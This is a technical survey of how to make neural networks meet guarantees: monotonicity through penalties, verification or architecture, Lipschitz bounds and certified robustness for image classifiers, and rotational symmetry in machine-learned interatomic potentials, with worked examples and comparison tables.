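Most teams that want monotonicity without a special architecture add a penalty to the loss wherever the slope has the wrong sign. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) explain in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* that small violations keep coming back because the penalty and its gradient are zero wherever the slope has the correct sign. Further training on the data can then push the slope across zero again.

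They fitted noisy data from a curve that rises except for a nearly flat, slightly falling section in the middle, repeated the training 100 times with different random seeds, and checked the slope at 10,000 points.

| Method | Runs without violations, of 100 | Mean training error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.092 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.093 |
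| Neural slack variable | 100 | 0.096 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana's architecture | 100 | 0.085 |

Lagrangian methods, which Ramirez and colleagues prefer to fixed penalties, adjust the strength of the penalty during training. The neural slack variable is a second network with positive outputs, and training moves the main network's slope towards those outputs. This method scored perfectly on the 10,000 points, but the result is still a learned tendency because nothing prevents a violation between them. The built-in constraint fitted the data best of the constrained methods. The unconstrained network fitted more closely still, partly because it could follow the falling terrace.

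The penalized networks' violations in this test were small enough for many applications to tolerate. Their steepest downward slope averaged about 0.0003, compared with 1.2 for the unconstrained network. In Tan's tests on synthetic credit histories, however, penalties helped only a little. Tan checked 128,724 pairs of histories in which one was at least as high as the other in every month. Unconstrained networks ranked 38.5–40.4% of the pairs in the wrong order, and penalized networks 34.5–35.6%, even though a monotone rule had generated all the labels. The monotone architectures made no such errors. The rates depend on the kind of comparison and on the rule behind the labels. On randomly raised histories alone, the penalized networks erred on 6–7% of pairs under one rule and 28–29% under another. Tan also reports only one penalty strength, so these figures don't show how often real applicants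 would be affected.

A proof can provide the guarantee that penalties lack. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) train a network with a penalty, then compute its lowest slope anywhere in the input range. If that slope is negative, they multiply the penalty by ten and retrain, repeating until the network passes. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the slope depends only on which units are active, so a solver can search through the combinations. This took under four seconds with 100 hidden units on a 48-core machine, but with around 1,000 the solver can't find the exact minimum. For deeper networks, they split the layers into pairs and prove each pair monotone separately.

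Verification accepts networks that a sign rule would exclude. The function

2·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

has a negative weight, yet its slope is 0, then 2, then 1. In one of their trained networks, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights.

Liu and colleagues also show why plots are poor evidence of monotonicity. They found a person in a criminal-records dataset for whom varying any one input moved the predicted risk in the right direction, but changing several together moved it in the wrong direction. The formula a + b − 3ab behaves like this for a and b between 0 and 1. Starting from (0, 0), raising either input alone to 1 raises the output to 1, while raising both to 1 lowers it to −1.

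Retraining a network on its monotonicity violations reduces them but doesn't guarantee monotonicity. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) found in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that, in the worst case, 98% of data points had a counterexample under an ordinary network. They added counterexamples with corrected labels to the training data and retrained, which removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data on average.

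For the rest they use an envelope, which works on any ReLU network without changing its weights. To predict for an input x, a solver finds the highest output among all inputs that are no larger than x in the monotone features and equal to it in the others:

F(x) = max f(x′) over all such x′.

Raising x can only add candidates, so F never falls. If the network predicts a lower price for a four-room house than for an otherwise identical three-room one, the envelope raises the four-room price to match. Monotonicity holds for every setting of the weights, so it is guaranteed by construction, provided the solver finds the true maximum. Each prediction takes up to a few seconds longer.

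The table compares test results on three datasets. COMPAS contains the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the models predict who will reoffend within two years. Loan Defaulter covers about half a million loans. Auto MPG covers the fuel economy of cars, and its figures are squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Loan Defaulter accuracy | Auto MPG error |
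|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 8.37 |
| Lipschitz network plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by weight sign | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 |
| Penalty, then verification | 68.8% | 65.2% | not reported |
| Counterexample training with envelope | not reported | not reported | 8.81 |

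Sartor and colleagues report all but the last row, which comes from Sivaraman and colleagues. The ranking may depend more on tuning and the choice of activation than on the method. On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues measured only 67.3% for a network with non-negative weights, against 69.3% in the table, and that gap is wider than the range of the table's COMPAS column. The figures do rule out a large loss of accuracy from monotonicity. On Auto MPG, an unconstrained network had an error of 9.33, higher than the errors of four of the monotone models.

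### Where the guarantee matters

In some applications the output is monotone by definition, so requiring monotonicity can't introduce a false assumption. For example, the probability that a patient has had a heart attack by a given day can't fall as the days pass. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) therefore models such probabilities using a network with squared weights.

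In lending, people choose to impose monotonicity as a rule. Tan writes that validation teams would reject a scorecard on which using more of a credit limit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. An exact rule also makes it clear what a rejected applicant should change, since a higher debt can never help. Wang and Gupta treat fairness in the same way in their rule for the bar exam, that better grades must not count against a candidate. But people may mistake such a rule for fairness in general. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that a monotone model can reinforce the same biases as the original, and that someone could impose monotonicity on a feature that should not have it.

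Tan extends the guarantee to histories. The model reads a customer's exposures x₁, x₂, … month by month (an exposure might be the amount borrowed) and keeps two running numbers:

eₜ = αeₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ),
mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ)).

Here e is a running total that gives older months less weight, and m is the worst month so far. The functions g₁ and g₂ are monotone, α lies between 0 and 1, and a monotone network turns the final e and m into a score. The proof is again by induction, this time over months. If e and m were no lower last month and this month's exposure is no lower, both are no lower now. If α = 0.5 and g₁ and g₂ return their inputs unchanged, the history 10, 0, 4 gives e = 6.5 and m = 10. Raising the first month to 12 gives e = 7 and m = 12.

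In these tests, the constrained model ranked customers about as well as unconstrained recurrent networks. But Tan argues that this is the wrong comparison for a lender, because lenders can already build a monotone pipeline by feeding monotone summaries, such as the average and maximum over recent months, into decision trees with monotonicity constraints. The constrained model mostly performed about as well as these pipelines. It did better, by up to 0.019 in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter), when the analyst's fixed summaries discounted old months at the wrong rate. But it couldn't properly represent some monotone quantities, such as the longest run of bad months, until Tan added them by hand.

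Some physical systems in engineering are monotone, which can make a safety proof feasible. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study systems in which a higher state or disturbance now never leads to a lower state at the next step, as in some traffic networks. They look for a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at most δ at the start, is above δ in every unsafe state, and never goes from at most δ to above δ in a single step. If such a B exists, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

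Checking the last condition normally requires covering the whole state space. If B and the system are both monotone, the worst case in any box of states is its top corner combined with the largest disturbance, so one simulator run checks the whole box. Alavi and colleagues also prove that if every state above an unsafe state is unsafe too, the system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists, so restricting B to monotone functions does not exclude any safe system. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. Under mild conditions, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

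The network for B is monotone by construction, but the barrier conditions must be verified after training, and the search for a certificate may fail. The proof also assumes that the real system is monotone and that the simulator is correct. The condition on unsafe states fits a tank that must not overflow, but not one that must also never run dry.

### Choosing a method and recognizing failure

For tabular data with a few dozen inputs, mixed activations or the activation chosen by weight sign are sensible defaults because they are exact, train much like ordinary networks, and did well in the comparisons above. A single lattice is attractive when there are only a few inputs and a reviewer wants to read the model. The envelope suits a network that nobody can retrain, if users can wait for each answer. Verification suits small networks whose owners will repeat the proof after every update. Input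 convex networks are worth the restriction they impose mainly when another program will minimize the output or analyze the set of inputs whose output is below a threshold.

A constraint that doesn't fit the data often produces a nearly flat response to the constrained input, or a training error well above that of an unconstrained network. Either the true relationship runs in the opposite direction, or the architecture is too restrictive, as a ReLU network with non-negative weights can be. Training a more flexible monotone model on the same data helps to distinguish the two. If the error drops, the original architecture was too restrictive; if it doesn't, the assumed direction is probably wrong.

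A more serious failure leaves no trace in the training error. The proof holds the other inputs fixed, but some of them may be calculated from the constrained one. Suppose a loan model must never lower an applicant's score when income I rises, and the debt-to-income ratio R is a free input. With I in thousands of dollars a month, training might produce

score = 0.1·I + 4·R,

perhaps because earlier lenders gave large loans mainly to reliable customers. An applicant who earns $2,000 a month and repays $500 has a ratio of 0.25 and a score of 1.2. After a raise to $2,500 the ratio falls to 0.2 and the score to 1.05. The model obeys its specification, since it never lowers the score when I rises and R stays the same, but no real applicant with debts can change one without the other.

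Credit histories have the same problem. Tan notes that lenders often use trends, such as the change in a balance, which are not monotone in the monthly figures. For monthly balances of 10, 0 and 4, the change from first month to last is −6. If the first balance had been 12, the change would be −8, and a scorecard that treats rising balances as risky would rate the customer with more debt as safer.

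The designer can fix this by also constraining the calculated input, in the direction that agrees with the constraint on the original one. Liu and colleagues do this for their loan data, requiring that the predicted chance of default never rise with income or fall with the debt-to-income ratio. A higher income lowers the ratio, and neither change can raise the prediction. If no direction agrees, the designer has to drop the calculated input or give up the claim about the original one. To find such inputs, a tester should change the raw quantity, recalculate everything derived from it, and then compare the two outputs.

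## Bounding how far an output can move when the input changes

A monotone model can still jump. If a credit score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when income goes up by one dollar, it has moved in the required direction and met its specification. A Lipschitz bound limits the size of the change. A function F satisfies the bound with constant L if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a controller has a constant of 2 newtons per metre and its distance sensor is off by 0.1 m, the force it commands is off by at most 0.2 N.

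Researchers have mostly used the bound to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. It gives a certificate, which is a distance within which no change to the image can alter the classifier's answer.

### From score gap to certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the highest. Suppose an image scores 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", the runner-up. The gap of 0.7 is the margin, and an attacker has to close it. The shortest change in the scores that does so lowers "cat" by 0.35 and raises "dog" by 0.35, and its length is √(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.49. In general, closing a margin M takes a change of at least M/√2. A change of length r in the image moves the scores by at most L·r, so the answer is stable for every change shorter than

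r = (top score − runner-up) / (L√2).

With L = 1, the cat image has a certified radius of about 0.49. Computing it takes one subtraction and one division after the network has run. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that rounding can make a certificate false.)

A useful L is hard to find. The constants of successive layers multiply, because a layer that at most doubles distances can double what the previous layer has already doubled. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. Ten linear layers with a spectral norm of 2 therefore give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which reduces the cat image's radius to about 0.0005. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, this radius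 is an eighth of one step in a single value, so the certificate is correct but too small to be useful.

The true constant may be much lower than the product bound. For example, one matrix might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks in general.

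Designers avoid this problem by building networks for which the product is accurate. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so any number of orthogonal layers in a row has a constant of exactly 1. Fixing L at 1 does not in itself reduce the radius, because dividing all scores by 1,000 would shrink the margin and the constant equally and leave the radius the same.

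### Three ways to control the constant

In the loosest method, the designer adds the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. As in the stopping-distance model, it usually brings the weights close to the target but not exactly to it. Ten layers with a norm of 1.05 each give a bound of 1.63 instead of 1. To certify the network, someone must therefore verify upper bounds on its norms after training.

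A parametrization makes the weights orthogonal by construction. Brau and colleagues list about ten, and the matrix exponential is a good one to follow in full. Take any square matrix θ of raw parameters and subtract its transpose to get A = θ − θᵀ. Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses its sign, so Aᵀ = −A. The effective weight matrix is

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

the series for eᵃ with a matrix in place of a number. Transposing each term gives Wᵀ = exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), and therefore

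WᵀW = exp(−A)·exp(A) = I,

just as e⁻ᵃ·eᵃ = 1. (For matrices this rule requires that the two exponents give the same product in either order, which A and −A do.) The argument never uses the values in θ, so training can move them anywhere. If θ has rows (3, 0.8) and (0.3, −1), for instance, A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.878, 0.479) and (−0.479, 0.878). This is a rotation by 0.5 radians.

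The drawback is that training has to compute the exponential and its gradient for every layer on every pass. Optimization on the orthogonal manifold, the curved surface formed by all orthogonal matrices, computes the exponential in the weight update instead. Each weight matrix W starts out orthogonal. At each step, the optimizer removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface, turns the rest into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and replaces W with W·exp(A). W and exp(A) are both orthogonal, so their product is too, and the new W stays on the surface.

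*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation these updates need enough to train networks with billions of parameters. Large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. For a rotation by a radians, stopping after A²/2 stretches lengths by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8, an error of 0.8% at a = 0.5 but only one part in ten million at a = 0.03. Since small errors add up over many steps, the program also replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. It is the training algorithm that keeps the matrices orthogonal, so ordinary fine-tuning can make them non-orthogonal.

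Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of those around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 85.0% to 62.2%.

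### Training for large margins

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may still certify only a tiny radius. If the correct class scores 1.41 and the runner-up 1.40, the certified radius is 0.007. An unconstrained network can widen this margin by scaling up its weights, but that also raises its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues show that the margin alone can be misleading. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

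The loss therefore has to reward margins directly. To certify a radius ε with L = 1, the margin must reach ε√2, and a hinge loss charges for any shortfall:

loss = max(0, ε√2 − margin).

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a wrong answer. With ε = 0.5, the target margin is 0.707. A margin of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.007, and a margin of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.697.

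Another approach adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's plus ε√2. The network certifies an image at radius ε exactly when "abstain" doesn't have the highest score, so an ordinary classification loss on the enlarged set of classes trains the network for certification as well as accuracy. Hu and colleagues use a refined version of this loss, and on ImageNet they train for radii up to 1.5 times the one they test.

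### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz bound

None of this carries over directly to transformers. Attention replaces the content of each position with a weighted average over all positions, and it computes the weights from products of the inputs. Take two positions holding one number each, x₁ and x₂, and set every trained weight to 1. The output at the first position is

p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(x₁x₂ − x₁²)).

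At x₁ = 0, the slope of this output with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4. The slope grows without limit as x₂ grows, from 1.5 when x₂ is 2 to 25.5 when x₂ is 10 and about 2,500 when x₂ is 100, so no constant L bounds it for every x₂.

Limiting the inputs to a fixed range makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but it can still be large, and the constants of many layers multiply. Some designs replace attention's dot product with a negative squared distance, which has a bound that worsens as the sequence gets longer. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. However, they describe a Lipschitz method for text that measures distance in edits and certifies how many an input can undergo before the answer might change.

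### Certified accuracy on images

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives both for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz architectures. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius, so its clean accuracy differs between the two radii.

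| Model | Parameters | Clean (36/255 model) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (radius-1 model) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

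These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image, each value can move by less than a tenth of a step. Even a radius of 1 is too small to turn a single pixel from black to white, which takes √3 ≈ 1.73. At a radius of 1, the largest model certifies fewer than a quarter of the test images.

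The size of LipNeXt's lead also depends on what it is compared with. At radius 36/255, its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained on the same real images, but only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet trained with extra images from a generative model. LipNeXt also has over 20 times as many parameters as BRONet. Its improvement over LiResNet at radius 1 is larger, especially in clean accuracy.

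On CIFAR-10 with generated images, a LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. BRONet reaches 87.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the same radii. The largest gain is again in clean accuracy. A designer can trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. For example, without generated images, an older architecture called AOL certifies 49.0% at the largest radius, against 45.9% for a LipNeXt model with 64 million parameters, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower.

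Larger models keep improving. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by about 16. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less, and certified accuracy stayed at about 27% when the network went from 64 to 128 layers. The amount of training data may become the limit, since on CIFAR-10 scaling up further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until the team added generated images.

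### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network to be stable but doesn't guarantee that it will be. At each step, an attack program searches near every training image for a change that raises the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The search can miss the worst change, so training gives the finished network no certificate. Testers attack the network and measure the share of its answers that stay correct. True robust accuracy can't be higher than this share, because a stronger attack might succeed more often, and it can't be lower than certified accuracy.

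*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest from 2024. For CIFAR-10 with Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, the best model has 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a smaller radius, 0.42. Part of this 31-point gap may come from attacks that AutoAttack misses, and part from certificates that understate the true radius. The constrained network may also actually be less robust. Attacking LipNeXt itself would help separate these explanations.

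On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under attacks that may change every colour value by up to 4/255. These figures can't be compared directly with LipNeXt's certified accuracy, because the permitted changes differ. The attacks are limited in how much they can change each value, but they can still move a 224-by-224 image a Euclidean distance of 6.1. The clean accuracies are easier to compare, and LipNeXt's is more than 20 points lower.

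Adversarial training has drawbacks too. Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean inputs, across four benchmarks, than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The computation required may also limit further progress. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model that took over 10²¹ operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. According to a fitted trend they also cite, this accuracy would level off at about 90%, and approaching that ceiling would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

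### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier without changing its weights. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that wins most often. If that class wins with probability p > ½, the answer is stable within

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and 0.99 gives 1.16.

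This is also a Lipschitz certificate. As Brau and colleagues explain, averaging over noise smooths out the classifier's jumps, so Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ whatever the original classifier does. The smoothed classifier therefore has the bound by construction. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. Each certificate therefore holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

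Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable for security-critical uses. A service that issues a million certificates a day at this level could issue up to a thousand false ones, which matters even though the standard seems too strict for a system whose cameras and software fail more often.

The sampling takes a lot of compute. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Extra samples also add less and less to the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.1%, the radius is 1.60 if all of 10,000 samples agree and 1.91 if all of 100,000 agree.

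Many versions of the method first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators, and then classify the result. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single network to classify noisy images directly. It improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average over the diffusion approach and cut computation by a factor of 85.

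Choosing the noise level σ is a separate problem, since low noise can't certify large radii and high noise obscures the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their error probabilities add up. The method used about 60% more computation and improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 16–20% over earlier methods of this kind, at radii from 0.5 to 1.

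Smoothing is especially slow for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a Lipschitz network that certifies a street scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates. Their certificate also limits how many pixel labels one attack can flip. Because the changes at all pixels count toward the attack's total length, an attack of length ε can flip the labels of a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². If three pixels each have a radius of 0.3, an attack of length 0.5 might flip any two of them but can't flip all three, since 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 is more than 0.5² = 0.25.

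### Harmless changes and stable mistakes

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed. Brightening every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by ten steps moves it a distance of 15.2, but a person sees the same scene, slightly lighter. That distance is 15 times the largest radius in the ImageNet table, so the certificate does not cover the change. Moving the camera slightly can also take the image outside the certified radius. A designer who needs stability under such changes has to specify them separately.

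For sensor inputs, the distance also depends on the units. If a controller reads a position in metres and a temperature in degrees, a radius of 0.5 treats half a metre and half a degree as equally large. Before training the network and stating a radius, the designer should rescale each input so that equal numerical changes represent equally plausible disturbances.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy can exclude wrong answers because the test images have labels, but a deployed system has no labels and computes its certificates from the model's scores alone. LipNeXt's model for radius 1 misclassifies 59% of ImageNet test images, and the formula assigns certified radii to those wrong answers too.

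*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with 60 people. Each of its 1,008 images was designed to make two networks confidently choose different classes, and people were asked to pick one of the two. Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with people about half the time on images built from its own disagreements. This is weak evidence of misalignment, because exactly one network matches whenever two disagree and a person picks one of their answers. A better test used 17 networks that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a gap that a certificate would not close.

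## Building in symmetry or learning it from data

Rotating a molecule moves its atoms a long way, so a Lipschitz certificate with a small radius doesn't cover it. Yet the molecule's energy has to stay exactly the same, and the force on each atom has to turn with the molecule. A network f is equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g)·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in a stated set, such as all rotations. Here ρ(g) is the matching change in the output. For forces, ρ(g) is the same rotation as g. For the energy it changes nothing, so the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x), which is invariance.

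A designer can build this equation into the network or train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data (augmentation). Machine-learned interatomic potentials are a good test case because some build symmetry in exactly and others learn it (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*). These networks compute the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from the atoms' positions, much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. A simulation moves the atoms a tiny step according to the forces, then recomputes the forces and repeats, often millions of times.

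### A network that cannot detect orientation

The earlier molecule example used distances between atoms, which rotation leaves unchanged. The same is true of inner products of the atoms' positions, measured from a chosen atom. If a and b are two such positions and R is a rotation, then RᵀR = I and

(Ra)·(Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a·b.

For example, (3, 1) and (1, 2) have an inner product of 5. A quarter turn takes them to (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), whose inner product is also 5. A network that receives only distances and inner products therefore can't respond to orientation, whatever its weights.

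If the energy is invariant, E(Rx) = E(x), the forces are automatically equivariant. The force is the negative gradient of the energy, F = −∇E, so differentiating both sides gives F(Rx) = R·F(x).

Mirror images also have the same distances and inner products, so this network gives a molecule and its mirror image the same output. That is correct for the energy but wrong for some other properties, such as the direction in which a substance rotates polarized light. Describing each atom's surroundings only with invariant quantities can also lose information. Many leading potentials, including MACE and NequIP, therefore use internal quantities that rotate with the molecule and combine them only through products that preserve the symmetry.

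These products take more computation as the angular detail increases, so designers limit the level of detail. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, show that this limit can prevent a model from representing the right answer. For example, if an atom has six neighbours at equal distances in the directions ±x, ±y and ±z, the six directions add up to zero. The corresponding sums at the next two levels of detail are also zero, so multiplying these sums together can't recover the arrangement's orientation. When the researchers fitted MACE models to an electronic property of gold, whose atoms have nearly this kind of symmetry, the models' predictions of components above the limit often generalized no better than predicting zero.

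### Training on transformed copies

With augmentation, the training program applies a random rotation to each structure and its target forces on every pass. The network can still respond to orientation, but doing so raises its loss.

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies this would take for different symmetries. They assume that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 Å (1 ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). An atom 4 Å from the centre can rotate to any point on a sphere with an area of 4π·4² ≈ 201 Å², and it takes about 20,000 patches of 0.1 by 0.1 Å to cover that sphere.

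| Transformation | Copies of each structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift within a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1 million |
| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² |

The estimates are rough, but they fit current practice. Nearly all modern potentials have symmetry under shifting and renumbering atoms built in, but developers disagree about whether to build in rotational symmetry too. A large dataset also reduces the number of rotated copies needed, because it already contains similar groups of atoms in different orientations.

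Transformers seem well suited to learning rotations. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes from a limited number of transformed copies. It learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale fairly easily, combinations of these less easily, and stretches and shears, which change angles, least easily. For the first three, it also generalized to transformations larger than any in the training data, although large shifts were difficult.

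The likely reason is that attention compares two positions by computing aᵀBb, where B comes from trained weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is the inner product from the built-in construction. After the network was trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, its attention patterns barely changed when the researchers rotated new shapes. Training had produced an approximation to the built-in mechanism. But the architecture doesn't require B to stay near a multiple of the identity, so this is still a learned tendency.

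Both approaches require the designer to choose the right symmetry. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on a pattern of petals that repeats at a known angle. A network with the wrong angle built in did worse than one with no symmetry. The experiment was small and exploratory, but this was its clearest finding.

### What a symmetry audit measures

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 published models for properties that the true energy and forces must have. For rotation, they took a cluster of 13 atoms, turned it in eight random ways, and measured two average errors: how much the energy changed (d_E, in thousandths of an electronvolt, or meV) and how far the forces failed to turn with the cluster (d_F, in meV/Å). The score is

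exp(−(d_E + d_F)),

averaged over clusters of ten different elements. It is 1 for a perfectly symmetric model, 0.37 when the errors add up to 1, and 0.007 when they add up to 5.

Most of the models with built-in rotational symmetry, including the MACE, GRACE, NequIP and Allegro families, scored above 0.98, and many scored 1.000. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which learn the symmetry, scored close to 0.

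A score of 0 only means that the errors add up to more than a few meV, so the large gap in scores doesn't show that the errors are large. An error of 10 meV and one of 10,000 meV would get the same score. For comparison, the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV, and a good PET model of water has an average force error of about 19 meV/Å. A model can therefore score 0 even if its asymmetry is smaller than its ordinary error. The bare clusters may also be unlike the crystals that many of the models were trained on. The audit reliably shows which models are exactly symmetric, but not whether the others are good enough.

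Rounding affects even models with exact symmetry. Two versions of MatterSim, whose inputs are rotation-invariant, scored 0.90 and 0.82, which corresponds to errors of only 0.1 to 0.2. Hänseroth and Dreßler warn that 32-bit arithmetic, which 50 of the 64 models use, adds to the measured error.

The label "equivariant" also doesn't specify which transformations it covers. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 for rotations but 0.04 in a test of mirror symmetry, which its architecture doesn't enforce. Such a model can predict a small sideways stress in a crystal whose symmetry forbids it, and in a long simulation this stress slowly tilts the crystal's cell. A buyer should ask exactly which transformations are covered.

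An auditor testing for symmetry has to transform the inputs, because an ordinary test set may contain few orientations. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, trained classifiers to distinguish original data from randomly rotated copies. If a dataset had no preferred orientation, no classifier could do better than chance. They found strong preferences in several standard molecule and shape datasets. An unconstrained model can do well on such a test set and fail on rotated inputs. Orientation can also help predict the answer, and both augmentation and built-in symmetry discard that information.

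### Where small asymmetries matter

In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) measured how the leftover asymmetry affects predictions for water. They trained a PET model on 1,593 configurations of bulk water with random rotations and compared it with the same model averaged over 36 orientations at run time. Such averaging can also serve as a remedy when asymmetry matters. In a simulation of 512 molecules, the two versions agreed on the liquid's structure and on how fast molecules moved and turned. In ice, where the energies of different arrangements differ by only about 0.3 meV per molecule, asymmetry changed the relative energies by about 0.02 meV.

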